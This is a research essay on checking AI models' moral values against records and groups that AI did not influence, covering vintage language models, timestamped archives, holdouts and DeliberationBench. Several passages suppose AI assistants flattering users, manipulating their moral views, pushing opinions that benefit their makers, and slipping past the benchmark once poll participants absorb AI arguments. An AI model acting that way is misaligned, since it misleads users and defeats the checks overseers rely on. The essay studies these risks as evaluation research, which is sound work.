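Researchers should also put the same questions to the leading AI models on the same dates and save the answers, because companies withdraw old models. They should keep part of the questionnaire unpublished. Keswani and colleagues note that developers have used the Moral Machine data to build AI systems as well as to evaluate them. An AI trained on a published baseline may match people only on the questions in it, and researchers could detect this only by asking unpublished ones.

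A baseline contains answers only to the questions researchers thought to ask. The World Values Survey didn't ask about promises in 2019, and nobody can add the question now. To learn what people thought about promises then, researchers have to look at what people wrote about them for other reasons.

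## Records of past moral judgments

People wrote about promises long before there were surveys of moral judgment. In 44 BC, the Roman statesman Cicero argued in *On Duties* that a man may break a promise if keeping it would harm him more than it would help the other person. His example is an advocate who has agreed to appear in court for someone, but whose son then falls dangerously ill. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross imagined that keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good and breaking it to help someone else would do 1,001. He thought that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

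A survey might record the same answer from Ross and Cicero, that people may sometimes break promises. Their books also give reasons and cases. Ross thinks that having made a promise is itself a reason to keep it, so he rejects the assistant's rule outright. Cicero's principle comes closer to that rule, but his example is a sick child, which is a much stronger reason to break a promise than the chance to do a slightly bigger favour. A researcher who has read both knows to ask whether the assistant would treat the sick child and the bigger favour differently, and why.

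Other records preserve other kinds of judgment. Laws show what rulers were willing to punish, and court rulings show how judges applied a rule to particular facts. Sermons record what preachers told congregations they ought to do, and letters record what people told friends they had done and how they excused it. These sources cover many centuries, so a researcher can check whether a particular view, such as one about promises, lasted for generations or became common only in the decade before chatbots.

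### Text from before chatbots

Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, compares text that no AI has touched to steel made before 1945. He explains that Geiger counters and other sensitive detectors use this older steel, often from shipwrecks, because later steel contains traces of nuclear fallout. He argues that text untouched by AI is also becoming harder to find, because AI output is hard to detect.

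The programmer John Graham-Cumming uses the same comparison for a website he presented in June 2025 in the post *Low-background Steel: content without AI contamination*. In a discussion of the post, copied on the site frontpage, he said he wanted to keep track of material known to be human work. AI developers have their own reason to want such material, because models that learn repeatedly from their own output can end up producing gibberish, according to *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*.

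The largest store of recent text is the Internet Archive, which has indexed over a trillion web pages, according to Lab News' *Epochs of contamination*. Its pages from before ChatGPT's release have an advantage over old books as a check on AI values. A 2015 forum thread about a broken promise may contain dozens of moral judgments, with reasons, from people whose lives resembled those of today's users.

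Unlike steel, new text will not become free of AI influence while people keep using AI to write. Fallout declined after countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and new steel is clean enough again for most instruments.

New writing about the past can also contain AI's mistakes. A commenter discussing Graham-Cumming's post asked several chatbots which old MS-DOS productivity program had a built-in game of Connect Four. He got a different wrong answer each time. The correct answer is AutoSketch, a drawing program. He worried that people would quote such answers online and that later models would be trained on them. An invented account of what Victorian clergymen taught about promises could spread the same way, so researchers need to know when a text was written.

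### Proving that a text is old

An archive's own dates are only as reliable as the archive. Lab News mentions that the Internet Archive suffered a major cyberattack in 2024, and an intruder or a dishonest employee could in principle alter old pages. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *time stamping an urgent neglected ai safety measure*, proposes cryptographic timestamps, which let anyone confirm that a text existed by a certain date without trusting the archive. They work in three steps:

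1. A program computes a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one letter.
2. The program combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains (a Merkle tree).
3. The archive publishes this last hash on several public ledgers that nobody can rewrite.

To check a sermon years later, a researcher hashes it again and combines the result with the other hashes on its path to the top of the hash tree. If somebody has changed the sermon to excuse broken promises, the final hash will not match the published one. The post estimates that the Internet Archive holds 780 billion items. In a collection that size, proving the date of one item takes only about 40 hashes, or 1.3 kilobytes, and the whole tree fits in about 50 terabytes.

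A timestamp from 2023 proves that a letter existed by 2023, so nobody forged it with tools from 2030, but it cannot prove that the letter dates from 1850. An archive can also sign and timestamp a statement that the letter is from 1850, but a researcher then has to trust that the archive was right.

Readers of the post raised practical objections. If a website recompresses its images or corrects a spelling mistake, the new file no longer matches the old hash, so somebody has to keep the original. One reader thought the project would need a full-time engineer at $130,000–250,000 a year, far more than storage would cost. A hash can't restore a lost text, so archives still need copies in several places.

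### Putting new questions to old texts

The oldest method is to read old cases for analogies. A researcher lists what matters in the promise case, such as a small gain, a neighbour who relies on the promise and no time to find another driver, and looks for cases with the same features. She has to judge which cases are similar enough, and AI advice may already have influenced that judgment. If she asks an AI to find the passages, the AI may miss those that don't fit how it frames the question.

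She also has to understand the words as their authors meant them. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues trained small models on modest collections of text from particular periods, which lets linguists trace changes in meaning without interference from later usage. Such a model could show whether "promise" once referred mainly to solemn vows.

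Reading old texts is slow, so researchers also score them by computer. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. GPT-4 rated a random sample of passages on five themes, including religion and liberalism. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict these ratings from the passages' embeddings and used it to rate the rest. The ratings for religion peaked in the 16th century, around the Reformation, and fell sharply after the 17th.

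The trend in religion is less certain than it looks. For the 19th and 21st centuries, the predicted religion scores fitted GPT-4's ratings worse than a single constant score would have. Changes in the mix of sources could also bias the results, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. By the paper's figures, a collection of mostly legal documents supplies about 69% of the text. If the texts from later centuries include more law and fewer sermons, religion will appear to decline even if people's beliefs stay the same.

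Legal records are also a poor guide to everyday promises. English and American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise if the other person gave nothing in return, so few rulings concern promises like giving someone a lift to the hospital. A researcher who relied on legal records might conclude that nobody thought such promises mattered.

### Models of each century

ProgressGym also includes language models that can answer questions that don't appear in its texts. Qiu and colleagues continued training two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, on one century's text at a time. This produced 18 models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st. They then gave the models a questionnaire on 19 aspects of morality and worldview, with each question worded in several ways because wording can affect a model's answer.

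The models' worldviews generally differed more the further apart their centuries were, but their scores for basic moral concerns were similar across centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these concerns have been fairly stable throughout history. The similarity could also come from Llama 3, which had learned modern moral views before its training on the historical text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

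Other modern models shaped the training material. Mistral-7B cleaned up the texts and translated those in older English or foreign languages into modern English, which may have replaced unfamiliar moral terms with familiar ones. GPT-4 selected about 3,000 practice questions and answers as timeless and free of moral opinion.

The result can be text about an old subject written from a modern perspective. When prompted with a question about how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model produced the answer that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be God's appointee. An English monk of the time might have asserted or disputed this, but he is unlikely to have reported it as a belief found in various countries. A researcher who asked this model about promises could get a modern summary of medieval opinion and mistake it for a medieval judgment.

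ProgressGym is mainly meant to help AIs keep up with moral change, and one of its tests simulates the feedback loop between people and AI. At each step, a model standing in for humanity learns from both the next century's model and an AI's answers. The test measures how closely the stand-in keeps pace with the historical sequence. The methods that completed it scored between 36.5 and 39.0 out of 45, but Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Since the century models capture history only weakly, the scores provide little evidence of how an AI would have affected real people.

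### Vintage language models

A vintage language model learns only from text written before a chosen date, so it does not start with a modern model's views. According to *History LLMs*, an essay on the Broadstreet blog, such a model needs carefully dated texts, a strictly enforced cutoff, and systematic tests for anachronism.

| Project | Starting point | Text it learned from | Where modern influence can enter |
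|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressGym (2024) | Llama 3, a modern model | One century at a time, from the 13th to the 21st | The original model, the modernized texts and the practice questions |
| Ranke-4B (announced December 2025) | No earlier model | Dated documents up to a cutoff such as 1913 | Misdated documents |
| talkie (April 2026) | No earlier model | English text from before 1931 | Misdated or annotated documents, and training in conversation |

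SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes Ranke-4B and its relatives as "aggregate witnesses" to the writing of their time. A model with a 1913 cutoff should contain no information about the First World War, so its judgments of 1913 politics can't reflect hindsight. The developers discard documents with doubtful dates and use the latest date when several are possible. They also check during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not after it.

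*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the larger talkie model, which has 13 billion parameters (numbers adjusted in training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The training text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. It stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright on works up to then has expired.

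One version of talkie answers questions in conversation, like a modern chatbot. The base version, which has had no training in conversation, continues whatever text it receives. A researcher could give it the start of a letter to a newspaper in which a man describes his promise and the favour he could do instead, and let it write the reply.

The base version can also be used to compare two verdicts without generating any text. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie, in bits per byte. Events after 1930 were more surprising, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. The same measure works for moral claims. Suppose a 100-byte sentence saying that the man must keep his promise scores 1.0 bit per byte, and an equally long sentence saying the opposite scores 1.1. The difference is 10 bits, so talkie assigns the first sentence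 about 1,000 times the probability of the second.

The model may rate a sentence as likely because it is a stock phrase or something villains say in novels, even if people of the time did not believe it. The researcher would need to test many wordings of each verdict and compare the results with those from a similar model trained on modern text. Levine and colleagues built such a model, a "modern twin" with the same design trained on web pages, and used it to compare abilities. If the twins also produced different verdicts on promises, the difference would probably come from their training texts, though web pages and old newspapers differ in more than their age.

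*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* suggests combining vintage models to simulate debates and legal cases. A simulated trial of the neighbour's complaint could produce arguments worth looking for in real documents. But the verdict would be new machine-generated text, so a researcher couldn't count it as another judgment from the past.

### How the present gets back in

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction, but they report some contamination in talkie. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

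Later facts can enter the training text when a modern document carries the wrong date, or when an old book comes with a recent introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing telltale modern phrases, but some modern text got through. If even 0.1% of the text were modern, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 2,000 books. Older software for turning scanned pages into text makes so many errors that models learn from its output only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Newer, AI-based software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

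Modern moral views are harder to detect than modern facts. If talkie can correctly name the president in 1936, later text has leaked into its training data. But an answer that a husband should not control his wife's money could come from a recent footnote or from a reformer writing in 1880, and a researcher can only trace it by searching the training texts. Leaked facts are at least a sign that modern opinions may have leaked too.

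Levine and colleagues introduced more contamination when they trained talkie to converse. They first used questions and answers drawn from period etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then a modern Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged talkie's answers to a range of tasks, and training favoured the answers it rated higher. Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected practice conversations with another modern Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

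Levine and colleagues admit that this feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After such training, the smaller version began answering in the numbered lists typical of modern web articles. The software developer Simon Willison names two main sources of contamination in talkie, which are help from modern models and text in the corpus from after the period. Claude rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its moral views. It may still have given higher ratings to answers that weighed both sides of a question as Claude does, but nobody has measured this.

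This matters most if a researcher uses the conversational talkie to check Claude. Claude would then have helped set the standard for judging its own values, a problem known in medical testing as incorporation bias. The base version of talkie avoids this problem. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use vintage models as the judges, which would remove Claude from the process, but the corpus would still contain later text.

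### Whose judgments survive

Most people in the past left no written moral opinions, either because they couldn't write or because nobody kept what they wrote. The writers whose work survives were mostly educated men with property, and many defended arrangements that benefited them. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature and that men should rule women. In the 19th century, American ministers defended slavery from the pulpit. A researcher can't treat every departure by an AI from such views as a mistake, though whether a departure counts as progress is a separate question.

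The record also leaves out events that the missing authors would have described. American slave states did not recognise contracts with enslaved people, so a master who promised a man his freedom could usually break his word without legal consequences. The master's letters may never mention the promise, though the man he made it to had good reason to remember it. Court testimony and the memoirs of people who escaped slavery preserve some of the judgments of enslaved people, often through a clerk or an editor.

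A large number of texts can give a false impression of wide agreement. Newspapers reprinted one another's articles, and ministers preached on the same commandments, so thousands of articles and sermons may reflect only a few independent opinions.

A vintage model hides these problems because it combines many writers into a single voice. People who left more text have more influence on its answers, so a judge with forty volumes of rulings outweighs a farmer who left one letter. The conversational version's answers don't show whose views they reflect. Researchers should therefore treat them as suggestions about where to look. If talkie answers that a small gain never excuses a broken promise, researchers should then find authors who wrote this before 1931 and see who they were.

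The record also contains no direct judgments about new technology, such as whether an apology written by an AI is sincere. The letter-writing manuals in talkie's training text offer a partial analogy, because they gave people ready-made wording for awkward letters. A researcher could look for complaints about copied apologies and test the AI on the reasons people gave. But an AI can tailor an apology to the neighbour, which a manual couldn't do, and the analogy doesn't show whether tailoring makes the apology better or worse.

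### Common ancestry

Even a perfectly preserved record may not be an independent check on AI, because the model may have learned from it. Developers train language models on large collections of books and web pages, and old books are convenient because their copyright has expired. If an assistant agrees with Ross about promises, it may have learned the view from him or from the many later authors who discuss his example.

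Ross wrote in 1930, so the assistant could not have influenced him, but it can repeat a mistake it learned from him. Agreement is poor evidence when one judgment comes from the other. The same applies to talkie. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related because they learned, directly or indirectly, from the web, which contains many old books and countless quotations from them. When talkie and a modern assistant agree, both may have learned the conclusion from the same books, so their agreement doesn't show that people in 1930 and an AI in 2026 reached it separately.

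The record is more useful for finding mistakes an AI acquired recently than mistakes it inherited from old texts. If raters' preference for answers that add up benefits had moved an assistant away from an older view of promises, comparing its answers with those texts would reveal the change. But if nearly every author before 1931 ignored the suffering of farm animals, an AI that also ignores it will match the record, so the comparison can't reveal the mistake.

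The record is also so large that it includes a defense of almost every moral view, including the assistant's. A company could quote Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians, who judged acts by their consequences, to show that its assistant's advice has a long history, while a critic could quote Ross. To prevent either side from picking convenient texts, researchers should choose the texts before they see the AI's answers. They can timestamp the list to prove that they did.

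### Records kept out of training

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of common ancestry by testing an AI on records it has never read. Many letters, diaries and court papers exist only on paper. Archivists could choose some that describe a moral problem and the writer's judgment of it, transcribe them by hand and keep the transcripts off the internet.

The post on timestamps describes a way to prove the age of private documents without publishing them. A program combines each document's hash with a secret random-looking value before building a hash tree. An archive that does this with its letters can later prove the date of one without revealing that any others exist. A researcher can then give an AI the facts in that letter without the writer's verdict, and compare the AI's answer with the verdict. Outsiders can confirm afterwards that nobody changed the letter to suit the result.

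A timestamp doesn't prove that the letter stayed secret, so the researcher can also give the AI the opening lines and see whether it continues them word for word. If it does, it has probably seen the letter, although failing to continue it proves little. To test the AI, she also has to send it the case, and the company may keep the conversation for later training. Each letter is therefore safe for only one test, unless the company agrees not to store the questions or lets her run the model on her own computers.

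Withholding a letter also doesn't make its writer's views independent of the texts the AI has read. A clergyman's unpublished letter of 1850 may repeat his published sermons or those of hundreds of other clergymen. In that case, the AI can predict his judgment without having read the letter.

Researchers could measure part of this effect by training two small models on the same texts, but adding the letters to only one model's training data. Suppose the model trained on the letters matches 85% of the letter writers' verdicts and the other matches 80%. The letters then account for 5 percentage points. The remaining 80% could still come from similar texts in the shared training data. Work by Fittschen and colleagues suggests that such experiments need not be expensive, since useful models can be trained on modest collections of text.

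Withheld records provide a better check when they come from people whose views rarely appear in the training text. Over 99% of the documents in ProgressGym's collection are in English, and talkie also learned mainly from English. Village court records in a language with few digital texts, or recorded interviews with people who never wrote anything, would be less related to what the AI has learned. Human translators, not an AI, should prepare them.

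An AI also has the most to learn from these records. If archives withhold the few surviving letters of servants or enslaved people, the next AI will know even less about how such people judged those with power over them. One compromise is to divide each collection at random, releasing half for training and keeping half for tests. Training on the released half would teach the AI something about these writers, but it would make the withheld half a less independent test.

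## When a preserved judgment and the AI disagree

Suppose researchers in the country with the promise-breaking assistant have two sets of reference judgments. In a survey taken before the assistant's release, 70% of people said that a small gain never justifies breaking a promise. In a holdout group that has never used the assistant, 70% still say so. Among users, only 30% say so, and the assistant agrees with the majority of users. Most people in both reference groups therefore disagree with the assistant. This is a reason to suspect the assistant, because they didn't learn their answers from it, but it doesn't show who is right.

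### Four explanations

| Explanation | What might have happened | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | Raters preferred answers that add up benefits, and users picked up the habit from the assistant | Users have never considered that the neighbour has a claim to his lift, and many return to the old view when someone explains it |
| The preserved judgment is wrong | People kept promises out of habit or fear of gossip, and the assistant made them think again | Holdout members change their minds when a person, without any help from AI, gives them the same reasons |
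| The facts have changed | A driverless taxi can now reach the neighbour in five minutes, so a broken promise costs him little | The groups agree once the question states whether a taxi is available |
| People understood the question differently | Survey respondents pictured a solemn promise, while users picture a casual "see you there" | The groups agree once the question describes one particular promise |

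Researchers should test the last two explanations first, because they are easy to test and may account for much of the gap. Suppose users and the holdout start 40 percentage points apart. The gap falls to 30 points when researchers ask both groups about a promised lift to the hospital, and to 22 when they add that no taxi is available. The remaining 22 points better measure how far the groups disagree about promises themselves.

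Researchers can ask the holdout such follow-up questions. They could also interview the old survey's respondents again, but many of them now use the assistant, which may have influenced their judgment. An old survey is therefore better for noticing a disagreement than for explaining it.

To choose between the first two explanations, researchers can also check when in training the assistant's advice changed. If an early version advised people to keep such promises and the advice changed only after training on human ratings, the raters' preferences are the likely cause. But the raters may have been right, so researchers would still have to examine the raters' reasons.

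Both sides may also be partly wrong, and the right answer could easily lie between them. For example, the holdout might insist on keeping a promise even when breaking it would save a stranger's life, while the assistant would break it to save someone ten minutes. Researchers can vary how much is gained by breaking the promise to find the point at which each side would break it.

### Reasons to distrust the preserved judgment

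If a company let an old survey overrule its AI, it could preserve old errors. An AI that had to match the General Social Survey's answers from 1990 would still condemn sex between two adults of the same sex, which most Americans no longer do. An AI that had to match older texts could repeat worse errors.

A deeper objection is that natural selection shaped human values without regard to whether they were true. Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments for this in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They compare discovering this to learning that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

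Some of these debunking arguments are local, meaning they target particular values. Dale and Saad cite the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that rule-based moral values are less justified than values concerned with consequences. Applied to promises, the argument would be that groups whose members kept their word cooperated better and left more descendants. People would then feel strongly about promises even if promises had no moral force of their own. On this view, the holdout's strictness is an evolved reflex, and the assistant has helped its users overcome it.

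However, the same kind of argument applies to the assistant. It learned from text written by people with evolved values, and its training then selected for answers that raters liked, which need not be morally correct. Someone who uses evolution to dismiss the holdout has to explain why the assistant's values come from a more reliable process. A global debunking argument, which targets all moral values at once, would leave nobody able to say which side is right. Dale and Saad call such arguments extremely controversial, and note that some philosophers reject them because they would undermine too many other beliefs.

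People who think morality depends on human attitudes may hope to escape the problem. If moral facts are whatever people would accept after careful reflection, it matters less that evolution shaped their starting point. Dale and Saad reply that reflection might lead people to give up a value once they learn where it came from.

A third objection is statistical. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) warn against training AI to match observed human preferences, because many of the errors in such data do not shrink as the sample grows. Some people never enter the sample, some refuse to answer, and some tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose 60% of people object to breaking a promise for a small gain, but one person in ten agrees with any statement. If the survey states that a small gain can justify breaking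 a promise, 54% will appear to object. If it states that a small gain never can, 64% will. This ten-point difference would remain with a million respondents, though researchers can measure it by giving each wording to half of them.

People's preferences can also contradict one another. A person might choose keeping a promise over doing a slightly bigger favour for someone else, the favour over an hour's rest, and the rest over keeping the promise. Any AI that ranks the three options consistently must disagree with at least one of these choices. Rodemann and colleagues point out that people often make such choices while agreeing that preferences shouldn't be circular. In that case, the person's disagreement with the AI reveals an inconsistency in their own preferences.

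Rodemann and colleagues also treat the feedback loop between people and AI as a case of reflexivity, people's tendency to react to conclusions that others draw from observing them. Reflexivity is a good argument against relying on what users say today, but a much weaker one against relying on a survey conducted before the assistant's release.

Their preferred alternative is to align AI with principles that its developers state openly, such as the rule that preferences must be consistent. They support this with a comparison of two ways of generating text with GPT2-XL, an early language model. One method scored higher on a measure of resemblance to human writing, and the other on a measure of coherence and variety. Human evaluators preferred the second method, by 66% to 34% for coherence and by 59% to 41% for fluency. But this test uses observed human preferences to decide which measure is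 better, so it doesn't show that developers can do without such preferences.

Rodemann and colleagues also distinguish training an AI on human preferences, which they oppose where developers can avoid it, from correcting it after people have inspected how it behaves, which they support. Their argument is therefore a reason not to train the assistant to copy the old survey, but it is compatible with using the survey to find answers to examine more closely.

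### Why a check can be useful even when it is often wrong

People can be wrong more often than the AI and still serve as a check on it, but they must make different mistakes. Suppose the AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions and gets 200 wrong. A panel of its regular users gets only 180 wrong, but the AI also gets all of those wrong, so the panel objects to only 20 of the AI's mistakes. A holdout that is as accurate as an unaided person in the copying model gets 300 questions wrong but, as before, objects to 140 of the AI's mistakes.

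Most of the answers the holdout objects to are still right, so a company that always deferred to the holdout would make its AI worse. The company should instead investigate each objection. If the company can then tell right answers from wrong ones even moderately well, the holdout will help it more than the panel of users will, although the users are right far more often.

Part of the argument from evolution fails because evolution cannot explain why raters at one company preferred answers that add up benefits. Preserved judgments can therefore still reveal a mistake that came from those raters, but not a bias that evolution gave everyone and that the AI learned from human writing.

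### Telling good influence from bad

Investigators have to find out how users came to agree with the assistant. Three tests can help distinguish users who have learned something from users the assistant has merely influenced.

Researchers can test whether the change in users' judgment survives the best counterarguments. They can give half of the users the strongest case for keeping promises and the other half a neutral text of the same length. They can give the holdout the strongest case for the assistant's view, written by people. If the share of users who take the strict view rises from 30% to 60% after they read the case for keeping promises, while the holdout barely changes, the users had probably accepted the assistant's view without hearing the other side. If the users barely change and most of the holdout adopts the assistant's view, that view probably has better reasons behind it.

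The second result could also mean that the assistant's side had better writers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so independent readers should check the facts in both texts. Researchers should also ask people again some months later, since the effect of a single argument may fade. If people still hold a view after these checks, they may hold it only because they are used to it.

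**Do people endorse how the change came about?** Users can't answer this from memory, because people in the trolley experiment had little idea how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them. Researchers could show users, with their permission, a summary of their conversations. A user might learn that she asked about promises 40 times and that the assistant never mentioned what the other person was owed. If she feels misled, her agreement with the assistant loses most of its value as evidence, though the assistant's view could still be right.

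If she approves, it may be because the assistant taught her to value quick answers over hearing both sides. Researchers can therefore show members of the holdout the same summaries, with names removed, and ask whether they would want to form their views this way.

**Does the change depend on trusting the source?** *Deliberation as Self-Discovery and Institutions for Political Speech* (Hafer and Landa, 2007) models an audience that accepts a message because its own beliefs already imply it, and contrasts this with believing a speaker because he seems trustworthy. People don't notice everything that follows from what they believe. A man who promised to drive his neighbour may believe that promises matter because others rely on them, and also know that the neighbour has already found another driver. When the assistant points out that nobody is relying on him any more, he can see for himself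 why that matters, so a stranger could have convinced him just as well.

Trust can greatly extend an assistant's influence. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an assistant so reliable on everyday matters, which users can check, that they also believe it on matters they can't check. The effect doesn't have to be permanent if users keep coming back before it wears off. An assistant's accuracy about train times is no evidence that its moral judgments about promises are right, so users' agreement based on this kind of trust adds little to the assistant's own opinion.

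Researchers can test whether users' new view depends on trust in the assistant by presenting its reasons under a different name, or by telling some users that it has given bad advice on similar questions. If users then abandon the view, it depended on that trust, but if they keep it, they may still be deferring to anything that sounds competent. Landes and colleagues found that the supposed author of moral advice made no significant difference, yet even a recommendation without reasons changed people's answers.

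### DeliberationBench

DeliberationBench compares AI's influence on people's opinions with that of Deliberative Polls, a process many people consider fair, so it doesn't have to decide which opinions are correct. Hewitt and colleagues took the changes in opinion from four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. They tested whether conversations with AI changed people's opinions on the same 65 proposals in similar ways.

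The proposals covered 12 topics. Six came from polls on American policy, with proposals such as giving every adult $1,000 a month or eliminating greenhouse gas emissions from coal by 2035. The other six came from a forum organised with Meta on how chatbots should behave, for example whether they may make jokes some people find offensive.

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, sending 6.6 messages on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Nobody had told the models to persuade participants. Everyone rated their support for the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

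About 44% of these participants said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points for policy proposals and 1.30 points for chatbot proposals, though some of this movement is probably noise.

The main comparison used the average change in support for each proposal. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, both for American policy (*p* = 0.02) and for chatbots (*p* = 0.01). Among participants who had talked about travel, the association was not significant for either set (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). The similarity therefore seems to come from discussing the topic, rather than from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

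Deliberation in the polls had brought the average Democrat and the average Republican 0.31 points closer together, but the AI conversations did not reduce the distance between them. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. Participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet it changed opinions in much the same way. How much people like a conversation therefore seems to be a poor guide to its influence on them.

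### From a positive correlation to a good influence

Hewitt and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, influence is more desirable if it resembles deliberation. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explain that this assumes opinions in the polls changed mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection. Even if that is true, a positive correlation is compatible with a lot of bad influence.

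A correlation measures whether two sets of changes rise and fall together, regardless of their overall level or size. Suppose deliberation changes average support for four proposals by −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, and an AI changes it by 0, 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, even though each of the AI's changes is one point higher and the proposal that lost support through deliberation loses none with the AI. The correlation would also be perfect if the AI changed support three times as much as deliberation did.

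A harmful effect on a few questions would be just as easy to miss. Suppose an AI matches the polls on 60 proposals but pushes people the opposite way on five others that affect its maker's profits. If the changes average zero and those five are typical in size, the correlation is still about 0.85. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one at a time, particularly where they benefit the company that makes the model.

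Kroner Dale and colleagues note that an AI could also move people in the same direction as a poll through faulty arguments or one-sided information, so they want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness. The polls took place before the companies released these models, so the similarity may also arise because the models learned from articles about the polls or from the same experts who informed the participants.

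The standard is also open to question. Ding and Pivato (2021), in *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, find in a mathematical model that deliberation improves a group's performance only under certain conditions. In the actual polls, someone chose the experts and wrote the briefing materials, and a different sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model could sometimes influence people for the better by moving them away from the poll's result.

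For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues do not treat a perfect correlation as the goal or want developers to train models to achieve one. They do regard a correlation of zero as a cause for concern, and a negative one even more so. DeliberationBench is therefore more useful for detecting possible problems with an AI's influence than for certifying that influence as good. The positive result makes it less likely that these six models were changing people's views in ways unrelated to deliberation on these topics. It provides little evidence about promises, because all the proposals concerned public policy or chatbot design. Getting that evidence would require a Deliberative Poll on everyday moral questions.

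### When poll participants use AI

The benchmark needs a steady supply of new polls because old ones go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out proposals on immigration, for instance, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. But participants in future polls will increasingly be AI users, and they will bring arguments they learned from AI into the discussion. The poll results could then agree with the AI because it influenced the participants.

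A small model shows how quickly this could happen. Let *s* be the share of a poll's effect that comes from arguments participants learned from the AI. The change in opinion on each proposal is then

(1 − *s*) × (change without AI) + *s* × (change the AI produces)

Suppose the two kinds of change are equally variable but completely unrelated, so that an uncontaminated poll would show a correlation of zero and raise the alarm. The correlation between the contaminated poll and the AI is

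*s* / √(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

| Share of the poll's effect that comes from AI | Correlation between the poll and the AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.71 |

With 65 unrelated proposals, a correlation of about 0.24 is statistically significant. So an AI whose influence has nothing in common with good deliberation could pass the test if only a fifth of the poll's effect came from its own arguments.

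AI may also have influenced participants before the poll begins. Suppose deliberation would once have raised their support for a proposal from 5 to 6, but AI has already persuaded them to give it a 6. The poll then shows no change, and researchers can't tell whether the AI had already given people the good reasons they would have heard in deliberation or whether the discussion failed to shift an opinion they had absorbed.

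Kroner Dale and colleagues also plan to simulate users, because testing every new model on people would be expensive. Researchers would run an experiment with people only when the simulation produced unusual results. If the simulated users are built from a language model that shares the tested AI's faults, the results may look normal and researchers may never run that experiment. Testing some randomly chosen models on people, regardless of the simulation's results, would guard against this.

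Organisers can slow the loss of independence by recording how much each participant uses AI and by writing the briefing materials without it. They could also form some discussion groups entirely from a holdout. If those groups change their minds in different ways from groups of AI users, the difference may reveal what the users brought to the discussion. The polls from 2019 and 2021 predate ChatGPT, so they remain useful for questions on which the facts have hardly changed.

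### Separating deliberation from competition

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made a more ambitious proposal to protect human judgment by decoupling deliberation from competition. In his account, people use deliberation to work out what they really believe and which AIs deserve their trust, while competition pushes them to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first.

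Christiano suggests that two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each have an AI compete on their behalf, by earning money and keeping them safe, while they deliberate at a human pace, perhaps for ten years or more. Alice and Bob would then tell their AIs what to do with the resources. If the AIs protect them well enough, the conclusions Alice and Bob reach won't depend on who is winning. They could instead stop competing until they have made up their minds, but that truce would have to cover economic development as well as fighting, since either could use new wealth against the other later.

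In the promise case, companies compete to get people to use their assistants. Many people would like to hear that they may break an inconvenient promise. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that training on simple customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Under Christiano's proposal, people would work out what they owe one another without the answer depending on which assistant sells best, and a holdout does this on a small scale.

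Christiano concedes that persuasion often fits neither category. Alice and Bob have to talk to learn from each other, but talking also gives each a chance to manipulate the other. Building AIs that do what their users intend doesn't solve this, because persuasion can change what the users intend. If Alice and Bob separate to avoid manipulation, they also miss each other's good arguments, and each may later wonder whether the other has become hostile. Members of a holdout face the same choice, because hearing users' best reasons for changing their minds also exposes them to the influence of the assistant that supplied those reasons.

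Christiano also accepts that competition currently corrects some mistakes in deliberation, because people who act on badly mistaken beliefs tend to fall behind those who don't. Someone completely protected from competition could hold on to a foolish idea indefinitely. This is a further reason not to let a protected group overrule everyone else, although he still favours decoupling deliberation from competition on balance.

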